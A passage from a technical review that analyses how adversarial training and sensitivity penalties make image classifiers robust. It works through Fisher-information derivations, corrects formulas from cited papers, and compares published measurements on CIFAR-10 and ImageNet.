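which is Gaussian with mean h(x) and covariance βGF_w⁻¹Gᵀ. A Gaussian with a fixed covariance C and a mean that moves with the image has Fisher information J_hᵀC⁻¹J_h. Therefore

F_z(x) = (1/β) J_hᵀ ( G F_w⁻¹ Gᵀ )⁻¹ J_h.

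Both papers print a different formula. In the same notation, it is

F_z(x) = (1/β) J_hᵀ G F_w Gᵀ J_h.

The proof by Achille and colleagues reaches the correct distribution for zₙ, but its last line uses the inverse covariance of the weights instead of the inverse covariance of the features. The two formulas agree if G is a rotation, which would require as many features as weights. In general they differ, and the printed formula can even change the information in the wrong direction. With one feature and one weight, G is a single number. If that number is 3, the noise on the feature is three times the noise on the weight, which should divide the information by 9. The printed formula multiplies it by 9 instead, so its result is 81 times too large.

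With several weights, the error takes a different form. Suppose one feature depends equally on two weights, so G = (1, 1)/√2, and let F_w be diagonal with entries 1 and 100. The factor between J_hᵀ and J_h is then 1.98 in the derived formula and 50.5 in the printed one. The second weight, which is tightly determined, dominates the printed formula, even though most of the noise reaches the feature through the loosely determined first weight.

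Some of what the papers infer from the formula still holds after the correction. Halving F_w halves F_z in both versions, and F_z cannot rise if F_w falls in every direction. But a fall in a summary of F_w, such as its determinant or trace, does not rule out a rise in F_z. If the diagonal entries in the example change from 1 and 100 to 2 and 25, the determinant of F_w halves and its trace drops from 101 to 27, but the factor in the derived formula rises from 1.98 to 3.70.

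The derivation also assumes that the features are linear in the weights, and it ignores how the noise covariance changes with the image. That change adds a term that does not depend on β, so the main term, which is proportional to 1/β, outweighs it when β is small.

A more serious difficulty is that F_w usually has no inverse. Each training image adds at most K − 1 to its rank, where K is the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so the rank is at most 450,000, while a typical network has millions of weights. Achille and colleagues add a Gaussian prior to deal with this, which caps the noise variance at λ² in directions that don't affect the predictions. But the variance in those directions stays at λ² however small β becomes, so a first-order approximation for small noise may fail.

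Noise on the weights passes the rescaling test. If the last hidden layer's incoming weights are c times as large, a given change in those weights affects the predictions 1/c times as strongly. The noise chosen for the weights is then c times as large, and so is the resulting noise on the features, which cancels the factor c in J_h. This holds as long as the prior is broad enough to have no influence.

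### The data-processing inequality

Whatever the noise model, a general inequality connects the representation to the output. Terzi and colleagues state it for a linear head as

tr F_y(x) ≤ tr F_z(x),

where F_y is the output Fisher information, written F(x) until now. Processing a noisy measurement cannot make it more informative about the quantity measured.

Barnes and Özgür (2021), in *Fisher Information and Mutual Information Constraints*, give an identity that leads to a short proof. If y depends on the image only through z, then

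∇ₓ log p(y|x) = E[ ∇ₓ log p(z|x) | y ].

The gradient for the output is an average of gradients for the representation. The trace of each Fisher matrix is the mean squared length of the corresponding gradients, and averaging vectors cannot increase their mean squared length, so the trace for the output is at most the trace for the representation. The same argument works in any single direction, so the inequality also holds for the largest eigenvalue.

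To show that y carries no more Fisher information about the image x than z does, Terzi and colleagues cite a theorem from Zegers (2015), *Fisher Information Properties*, that does not quite fit. The theorem concerns a chain of variables in which the unknown quantity affects only the last link. Here the unknown is the image, which affects the first link, from x to z, while the head is the same for all images. The chain rule in the same article proves the result instead. The Fisher information in z and y together equals the information in z plus whatever y adds once z is known, which is zero. It also equals the information in y plus whatever z adds once y is known, which cannot be negative. The information in y therefore cannot exceed the information in z.

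Weimar and colleagues rely on the same principle when they track Fisher information through their network. This information cannot increase from one layer to the next, as long as no skip connections let data bypass a layer.

The inequality guarantees that if the representation has small Fisher information, the output does too. Extending the result to adversarial training would require the converse, because TRADES penalises the output. But small Fisher information in the output guarantees nothing about the representation.

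### A feature that the head ignores

A network with two input pixels shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Its features are

h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = 100x₂,

and its head predicts class 1 with probability p = σ(h₁), where σ is the logistic function. The head ignores h₂, which is 100 times more sensitive than the feature it uses. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 on the features, the two Fisher matrices are diagonal:

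| | Entry for x₁ | Entry for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, F_z | 1 | 10,000 |
| Output, F_y | p(1 − p) | 0 |

At p = ½ and a budget of ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation for the prediction is along x₁ and causes a KL divergence of about 0.00125, while the worst for the representation is along x₂ and causes a divergence of 50.

Adversarial training does not penalize the second number. The loss is the same whether the factor in h₂ is 1, 100 or 10,000, so its gradient with respect to that factor is zero. This is true of TRADES and of the original min-max objective at any budget, so the quadratic approximation does not cause the gap.

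Real heads also ignore much of their input. A ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer. With ten classes, those features can move in at least 2,039 independent directions without changing the prediction. These directions are less isolated than h₂, however, because they share all the earlier layers with the directions that the head uses. A penalty on the predictions may therefore reduce their sensitivity too, and weight decay shrinks weights that serve no purpose. Measurements are needed to determine whether hidden layers become less sensitive in practice.

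Weight noise gives a different result for the same example. The weight behind h₂ has no effect on the predictions, so its entry in F_w is zero and its noise is as large as the prior allows. With a broad prior, h₂ drops out of the derived formula.

Suppose the head is fixed and the network has only one training image. The Fisher information of the weight behind h₁ is p(1 − p)x₁², so the noise on that weight has variance β/(p(1 − p)x₁²) and the noise on h₁ has variance β/(p(1 − p)). The entry of F_z for x₁ is then p(1 − p)/β, which is the output Fisher information divided by β. With more training images, F_w becomes an average over them, and the entry of F_z only approximately equals the output Fisher information divided by β.

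With weight noise, the claim that adversarial training penalises the representation holds, at least in this example, but only because the noise makes F_z a rescaled copy of F_y. The noiseless features still contain h₂ at full strength, and a different head could use it.

### New heads on robust features

Terzi and colleagues argue from the data-processing inequality that if a network's features are robust, any linear head on top of them must be robust too. If the features carry real noise, this is right for sensitivity as Fisher information measures it, because a head that amplifies the signal also amplifies the noise.

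Without real noise it fails. Take a single feature with a slope of 1 and imaginary noise of variance 1, so that F_z = 1, and let the head multiply it by 10. At p = ½ the output Fisher information of the actual network is ¼ × 10² = 25. This does not contradict the inequality, which applies to predictions made from the noisy feature. Averaging the prediction over the noise brings its Fisher information down to about 0.62. The actual classifier has no noise to hold it back, and the bound that does apply to it includes the size of the head's weight matrix W:

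λ_max(F_y) ≤ ½ ‖W‖² λ_max(J_hᵀJ_h).

A large head does not by itself make decisions fragile, since multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the highest one highest. The danger is a head that magnifies a small difference between features. Suppose that two features are

z₁ = s + 0.01t and z₂ = s,

where s is a stable property of the image and t, which is 1 or −1, is a property that an attack can reverse. Reversing t moves the features by only 0.02, so by most standards they are robust. But if a new task is to predict t, the head 1000(z₁ − z₂) gives a logit of 10t. It is right with more than 99.99% confidence on clean images and wrong with the same confidence on attacked ones. Real noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature would have made t almost impossible to read.

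Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a version of the corollary with the missing condition. Let f_y be the logit of the predicted class, f_j that of another class, and W_y and W_j the corresponding rows of the head. The decision cannot change as long as

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂.

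In the example, the right-hand side is 10/1,414, or about 0.007, and the attack moves the features by 0.02. A companion result limits the average increase in cross-entropy under attack to at most twice the largest row norm of W times the average over images of the largest feature shift.

They tested these results on two RobustBench networks adversarially trained against L∞ attacks, one on CIFAR-100 (a 100-class version of CIFAR-10) and the other on ImageNet. They kept the features fixed and trained new linear heads on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), and Intel Image (photographs of scenes).

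| Features from | New task | Average largest feature shift | Largest row norm of head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 4.4 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 4.6 | 84% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 3.1 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.0 | 87% | 0% |
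| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 1.4 | 91.2% | 85.3% |

The ImageNet features fail badly on two of the tasks, and large heads are not the reason. An attack moves these features by 1.27 on average on ImageNet but by 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. (Shifts are comparable only within one network, because of the rescaling problem.) Nern and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in the data, since the images in both tasks are much smaller than ImageNet's and had to be enlarged. Features that are robust on one kind of image can thus be fragile on another, which is a second gap in the corollary.

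The size of the head does matter when the features stay the same. For the step from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a penalty on the head's weights cut the largest row norm from 4.4 to 2.1, and the increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But the guarantees are loose. With the original head, the bound on that increase is 8.6, more than ten times the measured value. Only 13.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images met the condition for a guaranteed decision. All of those images were robust, but so were many that didn't meet the condition.

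*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) uses a different argument to show that robustness can carry over to a new task, in a model where each image is a mixture of a few underlying features plus noise. If adversarial training leaves every hidden unit responding to just one of those features, a head that minimises the clean loss on the new task is also robust. With ordinary training, some solutions perform equally well on clean data, but the new head is not robust. The guarantee depends on how the hidden units divide up the features, and it covers only the best head for clean images.

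## Measurements of sensitivity in standard and adversarially trained networks

In direct comparisons, adversarially trained networks had less output Fisher information than networks given standard training. Their last hidden layer was also less sensitive to the input, which the theory does not guarantee. It is harder to tell how much of their robustness either difference explains.

### The output Fisher matrix

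In 2019 Shi and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG13 and ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and computed the Frobenius norm of F(x), averaged over the test images, during training. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For the two-pixel matrix with eigenvalues 9 and 1, it is √82, or about 9.06. Shi and colleagues used it because they thought the largest eigenvalue took too much computation, although the small K×K matrix described earlier makes it easy to compute. The substitution matters little here because, with at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, the Frobenius norm is never more than three times the largest one.

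In standard training, the norm rose steeply with test accuracy. It also rose with accuracy in PGD training and TRADES, but to much lower values. Shi and colleagues show this in plots, mostly on a logarithmic scale, and give no numbers for the size of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues quantified a similar comparison in June 2026. They trained one ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on images altered by the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small L2 change that produces a wrong answer. The largest eigenvalue of F(x), averaged over 500 images, was 2.38 for the clean network and 0.82 for the adversarially trained one, a fall of about two-thirds. The CW attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified images that it turned into errors, fell from 93.64% to 29.60%.

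A 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 still succeeded on 86.67% of images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the training and test attacks. That is plausible, but the result also means that a network can remain easy to fool after its largest eigenvalue falls by two-thirds.

The choice of norm is part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues enlarge their images to 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 12.2. If the eigenvalues refer to these enlarged images, the L∞ bounds derived earlier place the worst case of ½ δᵀF(x)δ between 0.0004 and 61 for an image with a largest eigenvalue of 0.82. This range is so wide that the eigenvalue alone gives almost no information about an attack of this kind.

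### Ranking architectures by their eigenvalues

Zhang and colleagues propose the largest eigenvalue as a measure of robustness that does not depend on any particular attack. They tested it on three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, all trained against the CW attack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Mean of λ_max | Mean of 1/λ_max | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
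| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |

The transformer is the second most robust of the four networks by mean eigenvalue, but PGD attacks succeed against it more often than against the other three. Zhang and colleagues discount the PGD column because the networks were trained against a different attack. This is an odd reason, since an attack-independent measure ought to be most useful for attacks the network was not trained against.

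The two summaries of the eigenvalue also rank ResNet-18 and the transformer differently. ResNet-18 has a higher mean λ_max, which should make it less robust, but also a higher mean 1/λ_max, which should make it more robust. The mean of 1/λ_max matches the CW ranking exactly, but a few images with eigenvalues near zero can dominate it. This probably explains why VGG16 has a value of nearly 98,000 when its mean eigenvalue is 0.09.

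The VGG16 results are suspicious for another reason. When the networks had no adversarial training, PGD fooled the other three architectures on 99% to 100% of images but VGG16 on only 77%. An undefended network should not resist PGD that well. Croce and Hein found that extreme confidence can stall PGD. Extreme confidence also shrinks F(x), so it may explain both VGG16's low eigenvalue and its apparent robustness. AutoAttack could test this, but Zhang and colleagues did not run it.

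They also derive a robustness ranking from theory. The Jacobian of a network is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on its size. By comparing how these bounds grow with depth, they rank DenseNet-121 as the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet-18 and the transformer. They describe the measurements as largely consistent with this ranking. By mean eigenvalue, DenseNet-121 does come last and ResNet-18 comes behind the transformer, but VGG16 moves from third place to first, with an eigenvalue almost seven times smaller than the next smallest.

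In another of Zhang and colleagues' tables, the same four architectures appear in a different order on CIFAR-10. The mean of 1/λ_max is 11.44 for the transformer, 9.61 for ResNet-18, 1.40 for DenseNet-121 and 1.04 for VGG16, which matches the theoretical order except that the last two are swapped. Since the ranking differs between the tables, it cannot depend on architecture alone. Zhang and colleagues do not state how they trained these networks, so it is unclear why VGG16 drops from first to last.

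Comparisons between datasets are no more reliable. For ResNet-18, the mean eigenvalue was 5.95 on chest X-rays and 1.11 on ImageNet, yet the CW attack succeeded on 37.08% of the X-rays and 95.24% of the ImageNet images. The eigenvalue measures how fast the prediction changes near an image, but an attack's success also depends on how far the image is from the decision boundary, which depends on the data.

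### The separation between classes

Shi and colleagues went on to use the Fisher matrix to explain why robust networks are less accurate on clean images. They measured how well a network tells two classes apart by the KL divergence between its predictions on an image x from one class and an image x′ from the other. With d = x′ − x, they expand this divergence around x:

KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x′) ) = ½ dᵀF(x)d + higher-order terms.

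They leave out the ½ here too. They call the Fisher term the non-robust component, because a network that separates classes by making this term large needs a large F(x), which makes it fragile. They call the rest the robust component, because the higher-order terms are negligible for a small attack. In their account, adversarial training reduces accuracy because it stops the network from using the Fisher term.

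A Taylor expansion around x describes the network only near x, and x′ is far from x. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated images are roughly 20 apart in L2 norm, about 40 times the usual perturbation budget. In a network of rectified linear units, the derivatives at x depend only on the linear piece that contains x, so adding higher-order terms can't help predict what the network does many pieces away.

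The split fails even for logistic regression, which has only one piece. Suppose the logit is 6 for one image and −6 for the other. The exact divergence is 5.97 and the Fisher term is 0.18, so the split counts 97% of the separation as robust. The split is the same whether the weight vector has norm 4 or 400. But if the images differ along that vector, they are 3 apart in the first case and only 0.03 apart in the second, where an alteration just longer than 0.015 changes the decision. The higher-order terms also don't add up to the missing 5.79, because the Taylor series around a logit of 6 converges only for changes smaller than about 6.8, and the change here is 12.

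When ε is too large for the quadratic term to be enough, Shi and colleagues extend the non-robust component to include every term up to some order that grows with ε. The expansion is still around x, so the same objection applies.

Shi and colleagues also offer some indirect evidence that higher-order terms allow a network to be both accurate and robust. If they do, networks with more capacity for nonlinear behaviour should do better on both counts. Shi and colleagues trained five networks with TRADES and attacked them with 20-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A VGG13 without its nonlinear units reached 35.1% accuracy on clean images and 17.1% under attack. The ordinary VGG13 reached 72.4% and 42.3%, and a ResNet-32 with ten times the usual number of channels reached 79.5% and 49.5%. These results show that capacity helps, but not that the higher-order terms are the reason, since larger networks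 fit most objectives better and the paper reports no Fisher norms for this comparison.

None of this affects their training curves. Those record F(x) at each test image, where the matrix is a valid local measure.

### A theorem about the Jacobian

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, work with the Jacobian instead of the Fisher matrix, and prove an exact equivalence under stated conditions. Their networks use rectified linear units, each of which is either on or off for a given image. All images with the same pattern of active units form a region in which the logits are a linear function of the image:

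f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ.

The attack in the theorem tries to move the logits as far as possible. It maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q, the distance measured in a norm q, over all alterations whose size in a norm p is at most ε. If the whole set of permitted alterations lies in one linear region, this distance is ‖Jδ‖_q, and its maximum is ε times the operator norm

‖J‖_{p,q} = max over ‖v‖_p = 1 of ‖Jv‖_q.

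The operator norm is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. When both norms are L2, it is the largest singular value of J, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. Training on the clean loss plus λ times the attack's distance is then the same as training on the clean loss plus λε‖J‖_{p,q}.

The theorem also covers how PGD finds the attack. In the L2 case, if the current alteration is εv for some unit vector v, it moves the logits by εJv, so the gradient of the distance with respect to the image points along JᵀJv. With an infinite step size, projecting back to length ε keeps only this new direction. Each PGD step then multiplies v by JᵀJ and rescales it, which is the power iteration used in virtual adversarial training.

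The proof allows p and q to be 1, 2 or ∞. For some combinations, including an L∞ limit on the image with an L2 distance between logits, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard. In these cases, the theorem means that adversarial training and the penalty use the same approximate search, but it does not guarantee that either finds the true worst case.

The theorem's condition of an infinite step size seems to make little difference. In ordinary PGD training, Roth and colleagues found that robustness rose with the step size at first and then stayed level even at very large values. The choice of attack matters more. All their experiments use the cross-entropy loss, which pushes the logits along the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, whereas the theorem's logit-distance attack pushes them along the direction that J stretches most. The theorem therefore doesn't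 cover the networks they trained, and whether it describes them is an empirical question.

JᵀJ also differs from F(x) because it leaves out the covariance of the predicted label, so it does not account for the network's confidence. In addition, it counts an equal shift of all the logits, which does not change the predictions.

### Singular values of the last hidden layer

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured the Jacobian of its last hidden layer. For 200 clean test images and their attacked versions, they fixed each image's pattern of active units, passed many randomly perturbed copies of the image through the network, fitted a linear map to the results, and computed all the singular values of that map.

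Adversarial training substantially reduced the singular values. Under the Gaussian noise model from the previous section, F_z(x) = J_hᵀJ_h/σ², so the eigenvalues of F_z are the squared singular values divided by the noise variance. This experiment is therefore the most direct measurement here of the representation Fisher information. The result supports the claim of Terzi and colleagues that adversarial training lowers this information, at least for this network.

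Roth and colleagues report the singular values without dividing them by the spread of the features across images, so some of the reduction could come from smaller features, offset by a larger linear head.

Their second measurement, which does not depend on scale, is the cosine similarity between each attack and the singular vectors of the hidden layer's Jacobian. In every trained network, the attacks aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors and less with the later ones. In the earlier two-pixel example, the hidden layer's most sensitive direction had no effect on the head's output, so an attack on the predictions would have been perpendicular to the leading singular vector. In the trained networks, however, the directions that move the features most are largely the ones that change the predictions, which helps explain how a penalty on the output could affect the hidden layer.

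The alignment weakened as the attacks grew longer, which is expected if the network becomes less linear further from the image. It was stronger in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. Roth and colleagues infer that penalizing the loss gradient or training on one-step attacks should protect poorly, because a single gradient is usually a poor estimate of the leading singular vector. Their hyperparameter search included training on one-step attacks, but they report results only for the best-performing models. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* reports similar results for one-step and iterative training, which is evidence against their inference.

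They also measured how far the linear approximation holds. For alterations z of increasing length, they compared the actual features at x + z with those predicted from the Jacobian at x. The gap grew quickly in the standard network but stayed small in the adversarially trained one, even along attack directions, up to about the budget used in training. The Jacobian's largest singular value also grew sharply away from an image in the standard network and stayed low in the adversarially trained one. Measuring only at the clean image would therefore understate the difference between the networks.

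The theorem's condition does not strictly hold at these budgets, because some units switch on or off within the permitted region. Adversarial training made these switches rarer around test images but not around images of random noise, so the regularisation acts mainly where there are data. In practice, the equivalence only requires the Jacobian to stay roughly constant, and the measurements suggest that it does.

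### A matched penalty on the largest singular value

If adversarial training works by shrinking the largest singular value, penalising that value directly should give the same robustness. Roth and colleagues tested this with a penalty on the Jacobian of the logits at each training image. They adjusted the penalty's weight so that the network's clean accuracy (84.6%) was close to that of an adversarially trained one (83.6%). For a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, the clean accuracies were 91.3% and 91.8%.

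The penalised and adversarially trained networks were equally robust to a 10-step PGD attack across a range of perturbation budgets. The result also held on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and for L∞ attacks with the corresponding operator norm. Roth and colleagues could continuously substitute one objective for the other by blending them in varying proportions.

A penalty that takes less computation added little robustness. It penalizes the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, without using any images, and so limits the product that bounds the Jacobian. It reduced clean accuracy more, to 81.5%, but barely changed the measured singular values. This result also casts doubt on the theoretical ranking by Zhang and colleagues, which relies on the same kind of product, because a bound that doesn't depend on the data can change a great deal while the sensitivity at real images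 stays the same.

The successful penalty is less different from adversarial training than its name suggests. To compute it, the algorithm finds the leading singular vector v by ten rounds of power iteration, and in the version that Roth and colleagues found more stable, it then penalises

½ ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖₂².

The direction v comes from the Jacobian at x, but the step has length ε = 1.75, the same L2 budget as in adversarial training, so the network trains on its response to a full-sized perturbation. (Roth and colleagues standardise the pixel values, so this may not be comparable with the usual budget of 0.5.) The experiment shows that one linear approximation at the clean image is enough to find a useful direction, but not that penalising infinitesimal sensitivity would work equally well.

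Roth and colleagues checked that more PGD steps did not change their conclusions, but they did not use AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020. The two kinds of network were equally robust to PGD, but a stronger attack might show a difference in their robustness.

### Information in the weights

Terzi and colleagues concluded that a network can become robust without a smaller input Jacobian, which seems to contradict these measurements. However, they measured the weight Fisher information, F_w, and inferred the behavior of the Jacobian, which Roth and colleagues measured.

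They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different L2 budgets and estimated the variance of the noise that each network's weights could tolerate, which is high when F_w is low. The logarithm of this variance rose with the budget, so adversarial training lowered F_w. Their formula for the representation Fisher information contains both F_w and the Jacobian of the features, and a fall in either can reduce it. They therefore reasoned that the representation Fisher information could fall without a fall in the Jacobian.

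But the Jacobian could fall along with F_w, and they cite no measurement of it to rule that out. They also use the incorrect formula discussed in the previous section. In the corrected version, a lower summary value of F_w does not guarantee a lower F_z.

Their conclusion is still trivially true, because rescaling the features and the head, as in the previous section, can give a robust network a feature Jacobian of any size. Neither study measured whether a robust network's features are less sensitive relative to their own spread, which is the interesting question.

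Terzi and colleagues also tested a prediction from logistic regression, where the trace of the Fisher matrix is proportional to the squared norm of the weights. If deep networks behave the same way, adversarial training should shrink their weights. It did so only for budgets above 1, and they suggest there may be two regimes.

Weight norms and F_w are both hard to interpret in a ResNet-18 because its batch normalisation rescales the output of each convolution to a standard spread. Multiplying a convolution's weights by ten therefore barely changes the predictions but divides the Fisher information of those weights by a hundred. Where the weight norms did not fall, a change of scale could explain part of the fall in F_w. This explanation is less plausible above a budget of 1, where the weight norms did fall, because smaller weights would by themselves raise F_w.

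### Recent measurements of hidden layers

Ismalej (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared small fully connected networks trained on MNIST with either a standard objective or one of three adversarial objectives. In the last hidden layer, he measured how far an attack moved each image's representation, how much the overall distribution of representations shifted, and whether an attacked image kept its nearest neighbours.

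Adversarial training changed how the networks organised their representations, but the defence with the higher robust accuracy sometimes had the less stable representation. We would expect this from the analysis of linear heads, because the training objective constrains the predictions and the features can move in directions that the head ignores. However, raw displacement also depends on the scale of the features, which may differ between defences. MNIST is a much easier task than CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how often the defence with the higher robust accuracy has the less stable representation in larger networks.

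*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) makes a network more compressible and examines where it becomes vulnerable. It compares two CIFAR-10 networks with a single hidden layer of 400 units, one trained normally and one with a penalty on the sum of the singular values of its weight matrix. The penalty concentrated the matrix's strength in a few leading singular values. The network then amplified a small attack aligned with the leading direction so much that the attack dominated the representation. Neither network was adversarially trained, so the experiment does not test whether adversarial training would reduce the leading singular values. It does show that their distribution matters, because a penalty on the sum of singular values can leave a network with a few highly sensitive directions, and an attacker needs to exploit only one of them.

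## Penalising sensitivity directly

If adversarial training works by lowering a network's sensitivity, penalising sensitivity directly should give similar robustness without training on attacked images. Roth and colleagues' penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value matched adversarial training's robustness to PGD attacks. Other researchers have penalised a Fisher matrix, the gradient of the loss or changes in a hidden layer's output, and some tested against stronger attacks.

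### The trace of a Fisher matrix

Shen and colleagues trained networks in 2019 with the loss

ℓ(x, y) + μ Σ 1/p_k,

where the second term, the trace for the softmax outputs alone, costs almost nothing to compute because it leaves out the Jacobian. But it moves the wrong way when confidence changes. In the logistic regression example, raising the logit from 2 to 6 lowers the true Fisher eigenvalue from 1.68 to 0.039, while this penalty rises from 9.5 to 405.

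Most of the experiments used MNIST, where clean accuracy stayed at about 98.95%. With μ = 0.022, a one-step attack along the leading Fisher eigenvector fooled the network on fewer than 10% of images, even at an L2 length of 6. With almost the same penalty, other one-step attacks of that length fooled it on more than 60%. A network with low sensitivity in every direction should have resisted all of these attacks, so the penalty probably left the eigenvector attack with a poor direction.

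Against PGD with a random start, the average L∞ change needed to fool the network rose from 0.073 to 0.110. This is a real improvement, but 0.110 is still well below the customary MNIST budget of 0.3. Shen and colleagues did not compare their method with adversarial training. They did note that it resembles label smoothing, which trains a network towards less certain labels, and "label smoothing" describes the method better than "Fisher penalty" does.

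### The gradient of the loss

The gradient of the loss is a more useful target. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun penalised it in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, and many researchers later tried it against adversarial examples, with mixed results. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, used the loss

ℓ(x, y) + (λ/2) ‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖*²,

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm. In the L2 case this is close to a penalty on the trace of F(x), except that it uses the true label.

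The square comes from replacing the attacker's hard limit with a quadratic penalty on the size of the change. Suppose the attacker may make a change of any size t, but t²/(2δ) is subtracted from its gain. To first order, the net gain is t‖g‖* − t²/(2δ), where g is the gradient of the loss. This is largest at t = δ‖g‖*, where it equals (δ/2)‖g‖*². The linear term of the loss can therefore lead to a penalty that is quadratic in the gradient, without any Fisher matrix.

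A small gradient is not enough for robustness. Let m be the margin by which the correct class's output exceeds the highest other output, and let ω(ε) be the largest error of the linear approximation to m within the budget. Finlay and Oberman prove that no alteration of size ε can change a correct decision if

m(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε ‖∇ₓm(x)‖*.

Dividing all the outputs by 100 makes the gradient 100 times smaller, but it shrinks the margin just as much, so the network is no harder to attack. A network can also have a small gradient at the image and a steep slope a short distance away, in which case ω(ε) is large.

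Training on a gradient penalty normally requires double backpropagation, which differentiates the gradient again with respect to the weights. Finlay and Oberman avoid this with a finite difference. They move the image a distance of 0.01 along the normalised gradient, divide the change in the loss by that distance, and square the result. This takes two ordinary backward passes. The finite difference also penalises some of the curvature between the two points, which helps keep ω(ε) small.

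They trained a ResNeXt-34, a convolutional network with rectified linear units, on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, Carlini–Wagner, LogBarrier and the gradient-free Boundary attack. For each image they used the result of the most successful attack. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Training | Clean | L∞ 2/255 | L∞ 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
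| Standard | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training over the gradient penalty at about 5%. That fits the network trained at 2/255, but not the one trained at 8/255, which is 12.7 points ahead of the penalty when attacked at the larger budget and behind it when attacked at 2/255 and on clean images. The gradient penalty therefore resembles adversarial training with a small budget, as we would expect of a method that measures sensitivity close to the image.

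Their L2 results show the similarity between the two methods more directly. The average gradient norm of the margin was 3.05 after standard training, 0.40 after adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.35 with a squared L2 penalty. The linear approximation's error over a distance of 0.5 fell from 1.80 to 0.02 with either method. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.12 for the standard network, 0.74 for the adversarially trained one and 0.81 for the penalised one. The last two networks therefore had nearly the same local sensitivity and were about equally hard to fool, even though the adversarially trained one had been trained against L∞ attacks, not L2 ones. It was also more accurate on clean images (83.7% against 79.7%).

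### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer to adversarial training on a harder dataset. They first measured the average L1 norm of the loss gradient in published networks. It was 3,892 for a standard Swin transformer, an attention-based image classifier, and 37 for an adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, the norm averaged 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded.

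They then trained a Swin transformer on clean images only, with the loss

0.8 ℓ(x, y) + 1.2 (ε/s) ‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖₁.

Here ε is 4/255, and s = 0.225 accounts for the standardised pixel values. Apart from the two weights, this is the first-order approximation to the min-max objective under an L∞ budget. This network and the adversarially trained one it is compared with both started from a network with standard training, and their robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

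| Training | Clean | L∞ 1/255 | L∞ 2/255 | L∞ 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with 63% of the computation per batch. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The gap between the methods grows with the perturbation budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255, as expected of an approximation for small perturbations. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that adversarial training aimed at the smaller budgets might have done better there.

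This is the best evidence here that lower sensitivity at clean images accounts for most of the benefit of adversarial training. It supports the Fisher account less directly, because the penalty is the linear term for the true label and contains no quadratic form. The result agrees with the earlier conclusion of *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the linear term dominates.

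### Smooth and piecewise linear networks

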